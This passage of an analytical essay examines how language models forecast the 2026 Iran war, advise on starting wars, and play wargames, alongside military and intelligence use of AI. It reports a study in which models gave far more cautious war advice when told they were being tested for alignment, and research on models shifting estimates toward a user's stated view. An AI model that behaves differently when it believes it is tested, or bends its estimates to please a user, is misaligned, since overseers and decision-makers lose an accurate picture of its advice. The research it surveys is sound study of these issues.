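The researchers scored each checkable question by subtracting the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from 1. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always said 50% would score 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72. They did best on oil and gas markets, at 0.79, and worst on the war's spread to other countries and on political signals, both at 0.67.

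This measure rewards overconfidence. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.68 on average, and one who says 100% will score 0.80. The forecaster who says 80% does better under the Brier score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold models may look more accurate than cautious ones. GPT-5.4, which hedged most, came last with 0.63.

Brier scores estimated from the study's per-question results are about 0.11 for Kimi, 0.12 for Qwen and Gemini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.17 for GPT-5.4, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. All five models beat that baseline, but GPT-5.4 is still last, so hedging doesn't fully explain its position.

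Several of the worst answers exaggerated how far the war would escalate. Judging by the scores, the models on average gave about an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and a 62% chance that the United States could send ground troops. Neither had happened when the researchers scored the answers. The wording may partly explain the errors, because asking whether something "could" happen encourages a high estimate.

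Only about five of the 42 questions were about Iran's willingness to keep fighting. The models averaged 0.75 on these, slightly above their overall average. They scored 0.88 on whether Iran would retaliate but only 0.55 on whether it might begin seeking a ceasefire.

A week is long enough to check a forecast about retaliation but too short to check one about giving up. On 6 March, Li and colleagues asked whether the fighting could begin to ease, and an answer that looked wrong in mid-March could look right after 7 April. The 42 questions also cover only eight days of one war, so a model that misread Iran's government would probably get several of them wrong for the same reason. The researchers ran each question once and present the scores as a supplement to their reading of the answers. Newer models have since replaced all five that they tested.

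### News from the future

The researchers meant each model to see only what had been published before each turning point, but at least one answer contains later news. For the turning point just after the first strikes on 28 February, they asked whether Iran was likely to retaliate. Claude answered that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries, citing Fox News, and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father. The Washington Post reported on 7 March that no successor had been officially announced yet, and Fortune reported Mojtaba Khamenei's selection on 9 March.

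Claude could not have learned this in training, so it must have come from the prompt. A news site had probably updated an old article without changing its date, and the researchers downloaded the new version. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, the highest of the five models. The other four wrote about the American attack as something that might still happen, so they seem to have missed or ignored the later news.

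The effect on the results may be small, since leaving out the ten questions asked at the two points on 28 February raises the models' average Brier score only from about 0.13 to 0.14. But nobody has checked the rest of the collection, and articles about a war are among those that editors update most. Li and colleagues also date Mojtaba's succession to 3 March, several days before the announcement, so some of their questions about the new leadership assumed he had succeeded when that was still uncertain.

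### Whether the estimate or the decision failed

The agencies forecast Iran's actions well, and the president heard their forecasts. During the Vietnam War, by contrast, officials kept analysts' doubts about bombing from Johnson. The quality of the Iran forecasts and the fact that the president heard them also support the case in Just Security against calling the war an intelligence failure. Treverton (2026), a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that Trump seemed to have sidelined the agencies. Trump's press secretary and communications director attended the last meeting before the war, on 26 February, but Gabbard did not.

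Still, Trump's own forecast was the one that counted, and he went to war wrongly expecting that Iran would not hold out. He had already heard a better estimate. His error about resolve was an ordinary one, and it fits well with Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders trust vivid impressions over their agencies' evidence, since he had recently seen a raid succeed and an enemy respond weakly.

Trump's advisers also gave him reasons to discount the warnings. Analysts had told him he could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's forces, and he had said he didn't need regime change. Caine might warn about one danger and then mention that the supply of precision bombs was practically unlimited. According to the New York Times, Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled the first. When other problems came up, Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would manage them.

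Trump's error fits both rules that seemed to cover most of the earlier misjudgements. Iran was an enemy and weaker on paper, so the case can't show whether forecasters underrate their enemies or the weaker side.

The agencies' success is harder to interpret. They had overrated the Afghan government and underrated Ukraine's, but they were right about Iran's. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, credited their detailed knowledge of how the Islamic Republic replaces its leaders. She also said that no other force inside Iran could confront the government. If so, an analyst could have predicted the government's survival by comparing its strength with that of its unarmed opponents, without judging its resolve.

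A government can stay in power and still give way, so its survival and its resolve are separate questions. The July assessment directly addressed resolve, judging whether bombing would change what Iran was willing to accept. No one asked the models that question in a form that could be scored. The researchers also did not ask them before the war whether an attack would bring down the government, so the models' record can't be compared directly with the National Intelligence Council's.

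## What models weigh when advising on war, and how officials use the advice

A forecast of an opponent's resolve affects a war only through the decisions people base on it. In the Iran study, the models forecast events, but nobody asked them whether to attack. Other researchers have asked models that question, usually after telling the model that it leads a country.

### What raises a model's support for war

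Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a bare scenario. Each model played the leader of "country A" and had to rate, from 0 to 100, whether to order a full-scale invasion. The scenario included seven forecasts from analysts, each either "high" or "low". Each model rated all 128 combinations of forecasts ten times.

The average rating was 19, so the models mostly leaned against war. GPT-5 averaged 2.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 39.7. The table shows how much the average rating moved when a forecast changed from low to high.

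| Forecast | Change in support for invasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Domestic support | +14.3 |
| Probability of victory | +12.6 |
| Civilian casualties at home | −6.4 |
| Civilian casualties abroad | −5.8 |
| International sanctions | −5.8 |
| Economic shock | −4.7 |
| Military casualties | −3.7 |

Chupilkin concludes that victory and domestic support strongly outweigh everything else. The design exaggerates this a little because it splits civilian casualties into two factors, which together lower the rating by 12.2 points, about as much as likely victory raises it. Domestic support also ranks first because of Flash Lite, whose rating it raised by 34 points. Across the other five models, victory adds 11.1 points and domestic support 10.3.

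When Chupilkin gave GPT-5 a reason for the war, the probability of victory remained the largest factor. It added 24 points when the aim was to prevent atrocities and 23 when it was to defend an ally, but only 3 when it was to gain an advantage over a rival great power.

An adviser can reasonably give victory a lot of weight, since people die for nothing in a war that fails. But this makes the advice very sensitive to mistakes about the opponent. Domestic support also matters because it affects how long a country will keep fighting, and the CIA misjudged American support in 1966.

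### The same question presented as a test

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, repeated the exercise with 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He used five forecasts, which make 32 combinations, and ran each one ten times under two conditions, for 12,800 answers. The second condition added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". (Alignment is the match between an AI system's behaviour and what people want from it.)

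With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The next table shows the size of each forecast's effect on the rating, regardless of direction. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a model's own ratings varied.

| Forecast | Ordinary prompt | Alignment test |
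|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Each forecast was high in half the combinations and low in the other half, so squaring an effect and dividing by four gives its approximate share of the variation in a model's ratings. Under the ordinary prompt, the probability of success accounts for about a third of the variation and civilian victims for a sixth. Under the test prompt, success falls to about a sixth and civilian victims rise to a fifth. The rise for civilian victims is small enough to be chance, so the added sentence mainly reduced the weight the models gave to success.

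Chupilkin points out that this doesn't show deception. The models may have treated the sentence as an instruction to put human values first. But a ministry that tells a model it is running a safety test would still see more cautious advice than its officials will later get. It would also underestimate how much the advice depends on the forecast of success.

In the later study, the stated aim of the war was to make another government change its policy, so "probability of success" comes close to meaning the chance that the other government gives in. The prompt supplied this probability, so the models never had to estimate it. It was given only as "high" or "low", so the results can't show how differently a model would treat 70% and 40%. A model playing a leader may also answer differently from one advising a leader.

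### One rule and two estimates of the opponent's will

In an invented example, Lowland is considering bombing Upland to make it give up a valley. Lowland's model assigns +100 to success, −100 to failure and 0 to staying out, and recommends bombing if the expected value is above 0. Two analysts agree about the aircraft but disagree about Upland's government.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
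| Chance that the aircraft destroy their targets | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that Upland then gives in | 87.5% | 50% |
| Chance of success | 70% | 40% |
| Average value of bombing | +40 | −20 |
| Recommendation | Bomb | Stay out |

The difference comes entirely from the estimate of Upland's will. An engineer checking the model's rule would find it sensible and the same in both cases.

The recommendation changes when the chance of Upland giving in passes 62.5%. A small bias, such as the 1.4 points that English-language material added to forecasts about Ukrainian towns, would rarely change the recommendation unless the estimate was already close to 62.5%. An error as large as the one about Kyiv could easily change it.

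### Simulated teams and human ones

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves.

GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose an action, at least roughly, for 16 of the actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for only 9. The simulated teams were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and their members rarely disagreed. Telling the models that every player was a pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change what the team did. That is a serious weakness in a tool for judging how a particular group of leaders would respond to bombing. The models did respond when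 the game told them whether China wanted to escalate, but a real forecaster has to work that out.

All three models are now old. A newer paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four simulations that groups of graduate students had already played. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match 17 to 33% of the time, and by the second round the models matched the students little more often than that.

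This doesn't show that the models chose badly, because the students were not experts and another group of students might have disagreed with them as often as the models did. The models' explanations are more informative. They focused on stability and cooperation and included little reasoning about what an adversary might do.

### Models playing the enemy

Officials can also have a model play the other side. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NSI, an institute at George Mason University, describes an Arctic wargame in which people from NATO countries faced a Russia run by AI. NSI concluded that AI could keep up effective pressure on human players. But the model worked from weights meant to reflect Russia's priorities and its limits on escalation. The simulated Russia's resolve was therefore partly the designers' estimate, just as Hanoi's resolve was when Americans played Hanoi in 1964.

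In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Before each move, a model had to predict its opponent's next action. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 usually predicted milder actions than its opponents took, and Payne writes that it "chronically underestimated" their resolve.

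Claude made a similar mistake in a game with a deadline. On the second-to-last turn, when it was close to winning, it noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat and wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

The 2025 paper *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight. Payne's results only partly support this, because the models often predicted each other well.

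In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Real governments do concede, as Japan's did in 1945. A model playing Tehran might refuse to give in because models seldom concede in such games, and it would refuse just as firmly if it were playing a government about to collapse. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that Payne's study provides little evidence about nuclear crises under human control. That seems right, and it is a reason not to use such games to estimate a human government's resolve.

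The models' reasoning was far more adversarial in these games than in the students' simulations, perhaps because Payne required a prediction about the opponent before every move. Officials who ask a model only for a recommendation may get no analysis of how the enemy will respond.

### What governments are known to use

The best-known military system in the Iran war is Maven, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Iran was still fighting in July, by which time the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

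Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. He said that the systems don't assess whether striking more targets faster brings victory, and that leaders have confused the two.

The role of language models is less clear. In November Iran accused the United States of using Anthropic's Claude as well as Maven (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026). In June a senior Pentagon official said that American forces had used Grok, xAI's model, in the attacks (Cumhuriyet, *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi*, 2026). Neither the accusation nor the official's statement establishes what the models did. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes AI as helping American forces find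 and choose targets.

Intelligence agencies are also adopting AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency couldn't wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's own journal, that the agencies could become obsolete without radical change. Some politicians consult ordinary chatbots. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister said he used ChatGPT and the French model Le Chat for second opinions on policy.

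The officials O'Connor quotes discuss speed and targets, which are matters of capability. None of them says that Maven or any other tool assesses an opponent's will to fight, though officials may have described such a tool elsewhere, and agencies could have a secret one.

### Over-reliance, dismissal and agreement

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

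Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A forecast of resolve is harder to check than a target, because investigators can establish within days that a building was a school, but it may take years to learn whether a government would have given in.

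People also dismiss formal methods whose results they dislike, as Curtis LeMay did with the war games about Vietnam. But at least some people use advice from language models well. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, which found that help from language models made people's forecasts more accurate, though the participants were not officials with a policy to defend.

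Models can also adjust their answers to what the user believes, according to research by Sharma and others that Chupilkin cites. Suppose Lowland's model would estimate a 40% chance of success on its own, but a leader first tells it that he puts the chance at 70%. If it moves halfway towards his figure, it will say 55%, and its recommendation will change from staying out to bombing. He will also think that a second adviser has independently confirmed his view. This is another reason to ask the model first, and the documents he supplies mustn't reveal his view either.

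### Whether anyone would have listened

Several people were right about Hanoi in 1964, and an AI adviser that was also right would have added to doubts that did not reach the President. Trump, by contrast, heard good forecasts about Iran and went to war anyway.

Sometimes a better forecast wouldn't change the decision even if the leader believed it. Suppose Lowland's leader thinks staying out would ruin him and values it at −50 instead of 0. Bombing with a 40% chance of success is worth −20, so he still prefers it, and would at any chance above 25%. Lyndon Johnson's officials were in roughly this position once they had ruled out both leaving and a stalemate.

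Officials may also withhold unwelcome forecasts. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and cancelled security clearances are discouraging American intelligence officers from speaking up. A model has no job to lose, and a president can question it without going through his officials. But somebody still chooses the model, its instructions and the documents it reads, and an official who would hold back a gloomy memo could also leave it out of the prompt.

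Officials would have been most likely to listen to a correct adviser in the case of Ukraine, because they believed the forecast they received and a better one might have brought Kyiv more weapons. But a model trained on the specialists' articles would probably have given them the same forecast.
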